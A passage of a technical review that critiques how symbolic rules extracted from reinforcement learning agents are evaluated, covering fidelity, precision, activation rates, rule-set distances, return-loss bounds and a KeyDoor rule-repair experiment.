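| Time per simulation | 0.002 s | 0.032 s |
| Steps | 5.325 | 4.175 |
| Obstacle collisions | 0.0 | 0.33 ± 0.28 (79%) |
| Pedestrian collisions | 0.077 ± 0.406 | 0.07 ± 0.25 (52%) |

The paper concludes that the rule agent performs better because it needs fewer steps and hits fewer pedestrians, "neglecting the default action". It doesn't mention obstacles in this comparison. The original agent hit no obstacles, while the rule agent hit about 330 in 1,000 runs. Avoiding obstacles is part of the second-ranked value, while saving steps serves only the lowest-ranked one. Some of the saved steps may come from driving straight at obstacles that the original agent went around.

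The difference in pedestrian collisions, 7 in 1,000 runs or 0.007 per run, is too small to count as an improvement. If the original agent's figures also come from 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.015, twice the difference. The original agent's larger standard deviation means that some of its runs contained several collisions, so it may have hit someone in fewer runs than the rule agent did.

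With the weights from the original grid, the rule agent gains about 1.15 points per run from its shorter routes and 0.04 from hitting fewer pedestrians, but loses about 2.5 on obstacles. Its combined reward would be about 1.3 points lower than the trained agent's. This assumes that obstacles carry the same penalty as bumpy areas. The rule agent would score higher only if the obstacle penalty were less than half that size.

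The percentages are hard to interpret because the caption's only explanation is that the brackets include the performance of move_default. They probably mean that the default action caused 79% of the listed obstacle collisions and 52% of the listed pedestrian collisions. The learned rules would then account for about 0.07 obstacle and 0.03 pedestrian collisions per run. But the listed averages might instead exclude the default action's collisions, with the percentages giving its share of the total. The totals would then be about 1.6 obstacle and 0.15 pedestrian collisions per run, and the rule agent would have hit almost twice as many pedestrians as the original agent. An average of 1.6 obstacle collisions in about four steps seems too high, so the first reading is more likely.

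On either reading, it is unfair to credit the rule agent with fewer collisions without taking the default action into account. The car needed that action to complete its runs, and the average of 4.175 steps presumably includes it.

The obstacle figures also contain an error. Each run has a whole number of collisions, so an average of 0.33 has the smallest spread when 33% of the runs have one collision and the rest have none. Even then, the standard deviation is √(0.33 × 0.67), or about 0.47, so the reported 0.28 is impossible. It could be a variance or a misprint.

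### What the rules reveal about the agent's values

Veronese and colleagues say the rules show that the agent learned to "prioritize pedestrians' safety even to the detriment of speed". The rules sometimes fit this description. For example, they allow only a slow move when the goal is five cells ahead and one pedestrian is two cells ahead. But they also allow only a slow move when the road is empty, so the low speed is weak evidence of concern for the pedestrian.

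A ranking of values affects behaviour only when the values conflict. The rules don't cover conflicts between pedestrians and passengers, because they ignore obstacles. The original map may not contain such a conflict either. Its best policy scores perfectly on both safety and comfort, so it would still be the best if comfort ranked above safety. We therefore couldn't tell which ranked first even from a complete record of that policy. The agent that Veronese and colleagues observed occasionally hit pedestrians but never hit an obstacle. These collisions are no evidence for the stated ranking, but they don't mean that the agent valued obstacles more, since pedestrians move unpredictably and obstacles presumably stay where they are.

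The 2023 study extracted rules from only one agent. A better test would be to train several agents under different rankings and extract rules from each. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the behaviour of a simulated vehicle changes with the order of the values. If an agent that put speed above comfort produced the same three rules, the rules would not distinguish the rankings.

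The uncovered examples also matter more for alignment than for a general description of the agent. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, define a policy π as aligned with a person's reward function R, to within a tolerance ε, if

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here V*_R(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s, and V^π_R(s) is the return that π achieves. A single bad state violates the definition. The rules don't cover about 30% of the examples in the driving study, and these may include the states where the agent hits pedestrians or steers around obstacles. Brown and colleagues also point out that a tester cannot verify exact alignment by asking an agent only for its actions. Traces provide even less information than the answers to such questions, because the tester doesn't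 choose the states.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to using a strict ranking as the standard because it fixes the relative importance of values in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner appointment, but they argue that in other circumstances a promise might matter more than someone's welfare. They also think achievement belongs to self-interest rather than morality. This second objection has less force for the driving agent, whose own goal ranks last, because Knoks and Slavkovik accept that such an agent pursues its interests only within what morality allows.

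Extracted rules are more useful for finding possible violations than for certifying that there are none. For example, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) revealed the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) corrected misaligned Atari policies by editing tree programs extracted from trained agents. These edits change the extracted program but leave the fault in the original network.

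Rules about what the agent avoids would also help explain a value such as pedestrian safety. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) learn such rules by treating the lowest-valued action in each recorded state as one the agent avoids. They then extend the rules to related situations, such as mirror images, and enforce them while the agent runs. If the agent's return improves, it had not learned the general version of the rule. The method found weaknesses in eleven Pac-Man and highway-driving environments. It needs the agent's action values as well as its traces, and it judges rules by total reward. For the driving agent, the penalties for pedestrians and obstacles would have to stay separate, because the weighted sum penalizes a bump more than hitting a person.

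Even without negative rules, the three published rules can be used to design test scenes for the trained agent. One scene would place the goal five cells ahead and a pedestrian one cell ahead, where following rule 3 would mean driving into the pedestrian. If the agent turns aside, the rule misrepresents it in the kind of state the safety value is meant to cover. If the agent drives on, the rule has exposed a dangerous fault.

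## Measuring how well the rules match the agent

The three driving rules covered about 70% of their training examples. That figure depends partly on how the team built the examples, and it doesn't measure how often the rules would give the same action as the car in a new run. To measure that, someone has to compare the two on recordings that weren't used for learning, and decide how to score states where the rules derive no action or several.

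### Coverage, fidelity, precision and recall

Suppose a trained warehouse robot takes 100 steps in new runs, and a program applies the rules to each state:

| Actions the rules derive | Steps |
|---|---|
| Only the robot's action | 50 |
| The robot's action and one other | 15 |
| Only actions the robot didn't take | 10 |
| None | 25 |

If these steps were training examples, only the 50 in the top row would count as covered, because each example excludes the actions the robot didn't take. Counting held-out steps in the same strict way gives a fidelity of 50%. If the program chooses at random when the rules derive two actions, fidelity rises to 57.5% on average. If it also moves the robot forward whenever the rules derive nothing, and this is right in 15 of those 25 steps, fidelity reaches 72.5%. The last figure measures the rules plus a default action, so it will mislead someone who reads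 only the rules.

Precision and recall measure how well the rules match the agent on each action. Precision is the fraction of steps where the agent took the action, out of those where the rules derive it. Recall is the fraction of steps where the rules derive the action, out of those where the agent took it. Suppose a robot loads a shelf in 10 of 100 steps, and a loading rule applies in 9 of those steps and in 45 others. The rule's recall is 9/10, or 0.9, but its precision is 9/54, or about 0.17, so five out of six of its loading predictions are wrong.

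High fidelity is easy to reach when an agent nearly always does the same thing. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with three algorithms. One agent took the same action throughout its recorded runs, so a single rule with no conditions would match it perfectly.

A comparison with a simple guess corrects for this. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines skill as

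$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{explanation})}{D(\text{reference})},$$

where D measures disagreement with the original model and the reference is some simple predictor. Burger works with predicted probabilities and squared differences, but the share of mismatched actions can serve as D too. If the robot in the table moves forward in 60 of its 100 steps, always guessing "forward" disagrees with it in 40%. The rules alone disagree in 50%, so their skill is 1 − 0.5/0.4, or −0.25, which is worse than the guess. With random choices and the default action, their skill is about 0.31. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent with one action, the guess never disagrees and skill is undefined, which is reasonable because there are no choices to explain.

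Averages can also hide errors in the states that matter most. Burger fitted simple models to a neural classifier around 50 points where the classifier was almost undecided. The mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but 0.109 close to the point itself, and the skill fell from 0.74 to 0.26. For a driving agent, fidelity should be scored separately on the steps with a pedestrian within two cells, since there may be too few of them to affect the average.

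The average also depends on which states are used. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) distinguishes fidelity on states the original agent visits, states the extracted policy visits when it runs, and states picked for a particular question. The states the original agent visits are the natural default for an explanation. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, exact matches are too rare to be a useful measure. *ORCAID* (2026) instead reports the mean squared error on test data, separately from the reward the extracted rules earn.

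### Activation rate

In their 2026 paper, Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for rules learned from agents: activation rate, feature coverage, syntactic distance and semantic distance. The activation rate is the one that compares the rules with the agent. For an action a, it is

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\text{steps where the agent took } a \text{ and the rules derive } a}{\text{steps where the agent took } a}.$$

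The activation rate is the same as recall, so the loading rule scores 0.9 despite its 45 false alarms. Rules that derived every action in every state would score 1 for each action. ILASP is unlikely to return such rules, because its examples penalise extra actions, but a high activation rate doesn't show whether a rule is precise or far too broad.

To score a whole rule set, the team suggests adding up the rates of all the actions, or of all the rules. An invented case shows the difficulty:

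| Action | Steps | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| forward | 60 | 0.2 |
| left | 15 | 0.2 |
| right | 15 | 0.2 |
| load | 10 | 0.6 |

The rates for the four actions add up to 120%, which can't be a share of steps because it exceeds 100%. Their average is 30%, but the rules derive the robot's action in 24% of steps. Adding up the rates of individual rules can give an even higher total, because a step counts twice if two rules for the same action apply to it.

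In Veronese and colleagues' warehouse task, the total for the whole rule set rises from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. They don't say how they normalised it. The total is unlikely to be a plain sum of the rates for each action, because then no rate could exceed 30%, and they describe the rate for loading as high. Choosing one of the four actions at random would score 25%, whether the total is an average over actions or a share of steps. If it is an average, a rule that always derived "forward" would also score 25%.

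The final rules do only slightly better than guessing on that comparison. However, a low activation rate can also come from useful but incomplete rules, which apply in few states and are usually right when they do. The paper doesn't report precision, which would distinguish the two cases.

### The warehouse rules and their literal conditions

The team applied its measures to three tasks. In the two with several agents, it trained them with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm.

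| Task | Agents | Training conditions | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | one car in traffic | up to 15 vehicles, new rules every 100 episodes | not stated |
| RWARE (warehouse) | two cooperating robots | 11-by-10 grid, 32 shelves, two requested at any time, 100 steps per run | 10 |
| Simple Adversary | two defenders and an adversary | two landmarks placed at random in a square | 5 |

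The RWARE robots earn a reward of 1 for each requested shelf that they bring to a goal cell. Veronese and colleagues print ten rules for one robot, from the best of the ten repetitions. Four of them, with their conditions reordered, are enough to show the problems of reading them:

```
forward :- ego(n), good_shelf(north,V1), V1 <= 1.
right   :- ego(g), goal(east,V1), V1 >= 1.
load    :- ego(n), good_shelf(east,V2), good_shelf(south,V1), V2 <= 0, V1 <= 0.
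forward :- ego(g), agent(east,V1), V1 >= 0.
```

Here ego(n) means that the robot carries nothing, ego(g) that it carries a requested ("good") shelf, and distances run from 0 to 3.

An RWARE robot moves in whatever direction it faces, and turning is a separate action. The team's explanation of the top rule, that the robot moves one cell north and can then load the shelf, therefore works only if the robot faces north or if "north" in these atoms means straight ahead. The rule for turning right has the same problem, since a robot that already faces east would turn away from the goal.

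The loading rule requires both distances to be 0, but the team reads it as applying when the robot is "one cell directly below a good shelf". According to the simulator's documentation, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, robots drive underneath the shelves and can load only from there. The literal rule therefore makes more sense than the team's reading, if two zeros mean the shelf's own cell. Even then, good_shelf doesn't identify the shelf, so a different shelf might satisfy each condition.

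In the last rule, V1 >= 0 is true of every distance, so a robot with a requested shelf moves forward whenever it sees another robot to the east, wherever the goal is. It is hard to think of a reason for this, although the team says the rules it doesn't discuss seem to be of high quality.

During training, the activation rate for loading rose considerably, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. If the directions are compass directions, a better explanation than the team's is that the atoms leave out the robot's heading. With the goal to the east, a robot should turn right if it faces north, turn left if it faces south and go forward if it faces east. All three situations have the same atoms, so no rule can separate them. Loading isn't affected because it doesn't depend on the heading. The team attributes the difference to loading having no substitute, whereas three left turns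 can replace a right turn, but a robot with only 100 steps has little reason to turn three times instead of once.

The action map may also lack an action. The documentation and the team both name four actions, but the documentation gives each robot five action codes. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023) found in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that successful RWARE agents, including ones trained with MAPPO, relied heavily on action 0. In the other environment they studied, action 0 means doing nothing. If it means the same in RWARE, the 2026 rules cannot express that a robot waits.

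Veronese and colleagues also tested the final rules on recordings from harder warehouses, with either one requested shelf instead of two or 80 shelves on a 20-by-10 grid. Activation rates generally fell, especially on the larger grid, but the rate for loading stayed high. The team suggests reusing the loading rules in new settings. It would be worth measuring their precision there first, because a rule that is too broad keeps its high recall on any grid, and the loading action puts a shelf down if the robot is already carrying one.

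In Simple Adversary, the rates for the defenders' four actions rose together, and changing the size of the square made little difference. The adversary's rates for moving up and down were zero, which the team attributes to the landmarks being nearly level, but random placement in a square shouldn't favour level landmarks. If placement is uniform, the landmarks' heights differ by less than a tenth of the square's side in 19% of cases, and their horizontal positions are that close equally often. Counting the adversary's actions would be more informative than the activation rate, which is undefined for an action the agent never takes.

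### Counting predicates and scrambling their constants

Feature coverage measures how much of a rule set's text a predicate f takes up:

$$\phi(f) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } f \text{ in rule bodies}}{\text{all conditions in rule bodies}}.$$

The ten printed warehouse rules contain 24 conditions, not counting numeric comparisons. Ten are about the robot's own status, eight about requested shelves, three about the other robot and three about the goal. The goal's coverage is therefore 3/24, or 12.5%. Including the 14 numeric comparisons lowers it to 8%. Calculating coverage separately for each action and averaging the results raises it to 20%, because the only rule for turning right has two non-numeric conditions and one of them is about the goal.

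The team's plotted average for the goal falls from 25% to 20% over training. The printed rules come from only one robot, but they also give 20% when averaged over actions with comparisons left out. More than half of that 20% comes from the rule for turning right.

The measure gives equal weight to a rule that applies once and a rule that applies a thousand times. Weighting each rule by the number of steps it correctly accounts for would be an easy improvement, but it would not help with correlated predicates. At the junction, obs_front and same_lane had almost no coverage, and Veronese and colleagues conclude that they seem nearly unnecessary for representing the policy. However, the car may still respond to vehicles ahead if the distance predicates identify the same situations in fewer conditions.

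The team's other test of the predicates scrambles their constants and measures how much the activation rate drops. Suppose a loading rule requires ego(n) and applies in 9 of the 10 steps in which the robot loaded. If the program replaces the status with n, g or b at random, the rule still applies in about three of those nine steps, and its rate falls from 0.9 to about 0.3. The robot's recorded action remains "load" in all ten steps because the test doesn't show the robot the altered state. The drop therefore measures how much the rules depend on the predicate. It would be just as large if the robot ignored its own status and responded to something that usually accompanies it.

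*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers remove the inputs that an explanation marks as important, run the agent on the altered input, and check whether its performance drops.

Scrambling had little effect for any predicate in Simple Adversary, unlike in the warehouse. The team takes this as confirmation that all the features matter equally, but broad rules would produce the same result. For example, one printed rule moves a defender left if the target landmark is at most 15 units to the west. The possible distances are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, so a random new distance satisfies this condition four times out of five.

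Scrambling can also create impossible states. In Burger's experiment with census data, about 73% of randomly altered records broke physical constraints, for example by containing negative capital gains. At the junction, changing only one distance atom could make a vehicle both nearer than 5 units and farther than 18. The rules' behavior in such states is weak evidence of how they behave in real ones.

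### Distances between rule sets

The other two measures compare one rule set with another. For syntactic distance, let B₁ and B₂ be the sets of rule bodies that two rule sets have for the same action. The distance is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cup B_2|},$$

averaged over the actions. If each rule set has three bodies for loading and they share two, the union has four bodies and the distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

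Rule bodies count as shared only if they are identical. Suppose the agent loads when a shelf is at most one cell away under one rule set, and at most two cells away under another. The syntactic distance between the rule sets is 1, the same as if the second rule were about the goal. Two rule sets can therefore have a high syntactic distance even if they use the same concepts.

Redundant rules cause a similar problem. In their 2025 Pac-Man study, Veronese and colleagues found that the learner kept switching between two rule sets in one of five repetitions. Both sets had a rule for moving towards food up to two cells away if no wall was in the way, and one set had an extra rule for food one cell away. A cell with food in it can't be a wall, so the extra rule changed nothing. With four rule bodies in one set and three in the other, the syntactic distance would be 0.25.

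Sabbatini, Sirocchi and Calegari (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Comparison*, give partial credit for overlap. For each state, they take the region where each rule set's explanation applies and divide the size of the overlap by the size of the union. In a state where both loading rules apply, the regions are distances 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, which share two of three possible values, so the similarity is 2/3. Another version counts recorded states instead of possible values. If 40 states have distance 0, 50 have distance 1 and 10 have distance 2, the similarity is 90/100. They tested the measures on rules for diagnosing breast cancer, but the calculation doesn't depend on the subject.

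Semantic distance compares what the rules derive. For a state with atoms c, let A₁(c) and A₂(c) be the two answer sets. Then

$$\delta(c) = 1 - \frac{|A_1(c) \cap A_2(c)|}{|A_1(c) \cup A_2(c)|},$$

averaged over many states. On the 100 states just described, the loading rules differ only in the 10 with distance 2, so their semantic distance is 0.1 while their syntactic distance is 1.

The distance can change greatly depending on whether the comparison includes the facts of the state. Strictly speaking, an answer set contains these facts as well as the derived actions. If a state has 20 facts and one rule set derives "forward" while the other derives "left", the distance between the full answer sets is 1 − 20/22, or 0.09. Comparing only the actions gives 1. Veronese and colleagues report high distances, which suggests that they compared only actions.

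In that case the formula becomes 0/0 whenever neither rule set derives anything. Suppose this happens in 60 of 100 states and the rule sets disagree completely in the other 40. The average is 0.4 if the empty states count as agreement and 1 if they are left out. Such states could be common when activation rates are as low as those in the warehouse.

### From rule sets back to policies

Veronese and colleagues found that the semantic distance between the two warehouse robots' rules fell during training for every action except turning right, and they concluded that the robots' policies became more alike. In Simple Adversary, the distance was very high between defenders and the adversary, and nearly as high between the two defenders. They suggest that each defender learned to cover a different landmark.

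These conclusions require the rules to match the agents well. Let d be the share of states in which two policies or rule sets give different results, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares in which each rule set fails to match its own agent. Measured on the same states, these quantities satisfy

$$|d(\text{agents}) - d(\text{rule sets})| \le e_1 + e_2.$$

If each rule set matches its agent in 95% of states and the two rule sets differ in 30% of states, the agents differ in between 20% and 40%. If each rule set matches its agent in only 30% of states, e₁ + e₂ is 1.4 and the agents could differ in any share of states from none to all. This probably applies to the warehouse rules, if their 30% figure is a share of steps.

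The distances could also have other causes. Khlifi and colleagues attribute the similar behaviour of their agents to parameter sharing, where one network controls all of them. The 2026 paper doesn't mention whether its robots shared a network. If they did, similar policies would be much less surprising. In Simple Adversary, landmark_0 is the target for a defender but one of two landmarks for the adversary, so the same atoms mean different things to the two sides. Two rule sets that each picked one of four actions at random would already have an average distance of 0.75.

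Relearning the rules from a second set of the same agent's runs would give a baseline for comparing agents. If two rule sets from one defender are 0.60 apart and rule sets from two different defenders are 0.65 apart, the defenders differ little or not at all, even though 0.65 may look high.

The team's curves for the junction task need similar care. They show the distance between the rules from each stage of training and the final rules, and the team takes their slow decline as a sign of convergence. But such a curve must end at zero even if the rules never settle, because the last point compares the final rules with themselves. Suppose there are ten rules, and a different one is replaced with a new rule at each stage. The syntactic distance to the final rules is 1 ten stages before the end, 0.67 five stages before, and 0.18 one stage before. The curve falls smoothly, although the rules change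 as fast at the end as at the beginning. Comparing each stage with the next would give a constant 0.18, showing that the rate of change had not slowed.

Anyone with access to two agents, or two checkpoints of one agent, can compare their policies without rules by giving both the same observations and counting how often their actions differ. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports such a measurement for DQN, a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm. In a typical run on Atari games, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. This makes it quite plausible that policies keep changing after the return has levelled off, as Veronese and colleagues conclude. Counting these differences directly would show how much the policies change, and rules with high fidelity could then help describe the situations in which they do.

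## Running the rules in place of the agent

Fidelity weights every disagreement equally, although one wrong action can ruin a run and a hundred others may do no harm. To find out how much the disagreements matter, someone has to run the rules in place of the agent and measure the return. The activation rate that Veronese and colleagues propose needs only recorded traces, so it can't show whether their warehouse rules would succeed in delivering a shelf.

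Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, constructed a task in which higher fidelity goes with lower return. In a version with invented numbers and no discounting, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has 30 steps. There is a trapdoor nine steps to the left, and going down through it earns 30. A prize nine steps to the right is worth 29.5. The run ends when the agent collects either reward or walks off the left end. The trained agent always heads for the trapdoor.

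| Rule | Steps that match the agent | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 of 9 | 29.5 |

The first rule gives the same actions as the agent until the trapdoor, then leads past it. The second never gives the action the agent would take, because even eight cells to the right the agent would still have time to turn back for the larger prize. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if failing to take the agent's action there means losing all later reward.

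Both cases occur in milder form with trained agents. The two-bin CartPole rules matched the agent's action in about 90% of states but almost never solved the task. The DoorKey clauses matched the agent less often than the relational trees did, but collected about as much return.

### From disagreement to lost return

A bound on the lost return shows how much fidelity can guarantee. Let J_A be the agent's expected return and J_R the return of the rules. The agent here is the greedy version, which takes the action a(s) in state s. V_R(s) is the expected return from s when the rules choose every action, and Q_R(s,a) is the return from taking action a once and following the rules afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage,

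$$A_R(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) - V_R(s).$$

A positive advantage for the agent's action means that the rules would do better to copy the agent this once.

Now suppose the agent chooses the first t actions of a run and the rules choose the rest. With t = 0 the rules choose everything, and as t grows the run becomes the agent's own. Going from t to t + 1 changes only the decision in state s_t, and it changes the expected return by γ^t times the average advantage of the agent's action there. Adding up all these changes gives

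$$J_A - J_R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s_t,a(s_t))\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(s)\,A_R(s,a(s)).$$

The second form groups the steps by state. The weight d(s) is the discounted share of the agent's visits that go to state s,

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s),$$

and these weights add up to 1. This result is the performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies.

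Three more steps lead to the bound:

1. Where the rules and the agent choose the same action, the advantage is zero. Only disagreements contribute, and their weights add up to the disagreement rate e.
2. If no single reward is larger than Rmax in size, every expected return lies between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ). No advantage can then exceed 2Rmax/(1−γ) in size.
3. Putting this largest possible advantage into the identity for every disagreement gives

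$$|J_A - J_R| \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the same bound for policies that choose actions at random. It replaces e with the average total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are.

KeyDoor, the two-room key-and-door task in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, has Rmax = 0.99 and γ = 0.99. If the rules disagree with the agent on 5% of its weighted visits, the bound on the loss in return is 2 × 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.0001, or 990. The best return is about 0.81 and a policy that never reaches the goal gets −1, so no two policies can differ by more than about 1.81. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the rules could disagree with the agent on only about five in a million weighted visits.

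In any task, the bound is worse than the trivial limit of 2Rmax/(1−γ) unless e is below 1−γ. The bound is loose largely because the second step allows for an advantage of 198. In KeyDoor no advantage can exceed 1.99, because the large reward comes only once. Using 1.99 instead would reduce the bound from 990 to about 10, which is still far too high to be useful.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a different kind of guarantee, without the squared factor. It proves that the loss from learning on recorded runs need not grow with their length. The loss depends instead on the number of runs and the number of policies the learner can choose from, which favours small rule spaces. But the proof requires that one of those policies copies the agent exactly and that the learner matches every recorded step, so it doesn't apply to rule sets that leave examples uncovered.

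### Weighting each disagreement by its cost

Garrido-Merchán gets a much sharper bound by keeping the actual advantages. If D is the set of states where the rules and the agent disagree, then

$$|J_A - J_R| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D} d(s)\,|A_R(s,a(s))|.$$

Suppose the rules disagree with an agent in two kinds of situation, with γ = 0.99:

| Disagreement | Weight of visits | Advantage of the agent's action | Contribution to the bound |
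|---|---|---|---|
| The rules pass a pillar on the other side, over the same distance | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |
| The rules walk past the key | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Dividing the weight 0.001 by 1−γ gives 0.1, so the agent reaches the second situation about once in ten runs. The rules lose 0.5 each time, so the total loss is at most 0.05. The earlier bound gives 990 for the same 5% disagreement because it counts each trip round the pillar as a possible catastrophe.

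If all the advantages have the same sign, the bound equals the true difference in return. If none are positive, the disagreements cause no loss, and the bound equals the gain in return. With mixed signs, gains and losses partly cancel in the true difference but add up in the bound. To bound the loss alone, one can sum only the positive terms.

The calculation needs a complete model of the environment. A program must list every reachable state and know the reward and transition probabilities for every action. It can then find V_R by solving one linear equation per state,

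$$V_R(s) = R(s,r(s)) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,r(s),s')\,V_R(s'),$$

where r(s) is the action the rules choose. A similar set of equations gives the visit weights. This is feasible for KeyDoor's 16,944 states but not for LunarLander, whose states are continuous.

Anyone with such a model can also compute the exact difference between the two returns, so the bound isn't needed as a guarantee. Its individual terms are more useful than its total, because sorting the disagreements by how much each adds to the bound shows which to examine first.

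Two other methods can find the disagreements that lose the most return without listing every state. If the agent has action values, one can run the rules and, at each step, subtract the agent's value for the action the rules choose from its value for the action it would choose itself. Bastani and colleagues prove that the expected sum of these differences over a run equals the return lost. In the corridor, always going left has a single difference of 30, at the trapdoor, while always going right has eight differences of 0 and one of 0.5. However, a trained network's action values are only estimates, and some agents have none.

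The other method adapts a sampling procedure by Kakade and Langford and needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state. It runs the agent and stops at each step with probability 1−γ, which selects states with the weights d(s). From the selected state, it takes one action from the agent and the rest from the rules. It then returns to the same state and takes every action from the rules. The average difference between the two results estimates the advantage. Running both policies from the start is simpler for comparing overall return, but restarting shows where the difference arises.

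The return lost by taking a wrong action can also guide the learning. VIPER, Bastani and colleagues' tree learner, samples training states in proportion to V(s) − min Q(s,a), the expected return the agent would lose by taking the worst action. A rule learner such as ILASP could use the same quantity to set the penalty for each uncovered example, so that it would not leave a critical state uncovered just to make the rules two conditions shorter.

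### The KeyDoor experiment

KeyDoor has four rows, with three columns to the left of a wall and two to the right. The agent and the key start in the left room, the goal is in the right room, and the door's row changes from run to run. The agent can move in four directions, pick up the key and toggle the door. It receives a reward of -0.01 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal. The best possible return, 0.8122, corresponds to runs of about ten steps.

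Garrido-Merchán trained fifteen agents, each with a different random seed, until their greedy versions reached the goal at least 95% of the time, which took between 369,000 and 451,000 steps. A second set of fifteen agents trained for only 299,008 steps. The program learned an ordered list of clauses from each agent's greedy action in every reachable state.

An editing stage then tried to raise the return of each list by adding a more specific clause, changing the order of the clauses or deleting any clause except the default. It kept an edit only if the exact return rose by at least a fixed margin, and stopped when no available edit met that condition. The return therefore never falls, and the search must end because the return can't rise by a fixed margin forever. But the search may stop below the optimum if further progress needs two edits at once.

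The table gives average returns, with the agents' figures worked out from the differences that the paper reports.

| Policy | Converged agents | Undertrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, sampling its actions | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Agent, acting greedily | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Learned rules | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Edited rules | 0.81 | 0.81 |

For the converged agents, the learned rules had six clauses and were already optimal for every seed, so no edits were accepted. For the undertrained agents, the learned rules did worse than the sampling agent in ten of fifteen cases. After at most two edits, the rules reached the goal every time and beat the sampling agent in all fifteen. The paper's abstract says that the edited program is optimal for every seed, but the detailed results show one undertrained seed stopping at 0.8108, just below the optimum, which confirms that the search can get stuck.

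The learned rules outperformed the greedy agent even before they were edited, although the program had learned them by copying that agent. The paper attributes this to the way a short list of rules generalises across states. The hand-written path search probably accounts for much of the improvement, because it makes a clause such as "move towards the key" correct even in states where the network would send the agent into a corner.

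The two bounds compare the rules with the greedy agent. These figures are averages over the middle half of the seeds:

| Rules | Disagreement e | First bound | Sharper bound | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged, learned | 0.050 | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Undertrained, learned | 0.292 | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| Undertrained, edited | 0.315 | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

The true differences are all in the rules' favour. For the converged agents, the sharper bound is lower than the first by a median factor of about 13,700. It equals the true difference because the agent's action was never better than the rules' action where the two disagreed. The same was true of the edited rules for fourteen of the fifteen undertrained agents.

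The rules learned for the undertrained agents made some choices that were better than the agent's and some that were worse, so the bound is about twice the true difference. Very roughly, the better choices gained 0.55 and the worse ones lost 0.19. The bound was below 1 in 13 of the 15 seeds. The paper's table lists only 5 of 15 under "non-vacuous seeds" because that column counts the seeds where the signs agree.

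### A better controller and a worse explanation

The edited rules for the undertrained agents matched the agent in only about 71% of the states it visited. Editing raised the rules' return from 0.61 to 0.81, but it also raised their disagreement with the greedy agent, weighted by how often the agent visited each state, from 0.292 to 0.315. Garrido-Merchán describes the result as a repaired program rather than a faithful copy.

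Because of the repairs, someone who read the edited program as an explanation of these agents would learn how to solve the task but not how often the agents fail, which an auditor would most want to know. The undertrained greedy agents reached the goal in only about 70% of runs. A failed run gets a return near −1 instead of about 0.81, so failures in 30% of runs would account for 0.54 of the 0.57 difference between these agents and the edited rules. The disagreement rate is also close to 30%, which suggests that the agents and the rules disagree mainly where the agents are stuck.

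The converged agents have a smaller version of the same problem, even without editing. Failures in 4% of runs would explain the whole difference of 0.073 between them and their learned rules. Even at 95% fidelity, the 5% of decisions where the rules differ from the agent may contain nearly all of the agent's failures.

Garrido-Merchán also asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to repair the learned rules of three undertrained agents. Claude found that the clause for walking to the key had a condition about the door, which left an agent without the key stuck beside the door. Claude wrote four new clauses, and all of them passed the same return test. The programs' returns rose from 0.498, 0.498 and 0.344 to the optimum. The automatic search had needed 65, 98 and 57 evaluations to repair the same three programs, so Claude's diagnosis avoided a lot of trial and error, at least on this small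 task.

Where the faulty condition came from matters if the rules are meant to explain the agent, but not if they only serve as a controller. The agent may really have hesitated beside the door when it had no key. If so, the faulty clause was a correct description and the repair made it false. But if the learner added the condition by mistake, the repair could bring the rules closer to the agent's behavior. Querying the agent in those states would show which happened, but the editing stage checks only the return.

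High return can also influence which explanation people choose. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) used a decision tree for a user study on Ms. Pac-Man because it gave the clearest rules and outperformed the agent it was explaining. By the performance-difference identity, a policy with a different expected return must choose actions differently from the agent in at least one state. The tree's higher score was therefore a reason for caution in using it to explain the agent, even though it favored using the tree to play the game.

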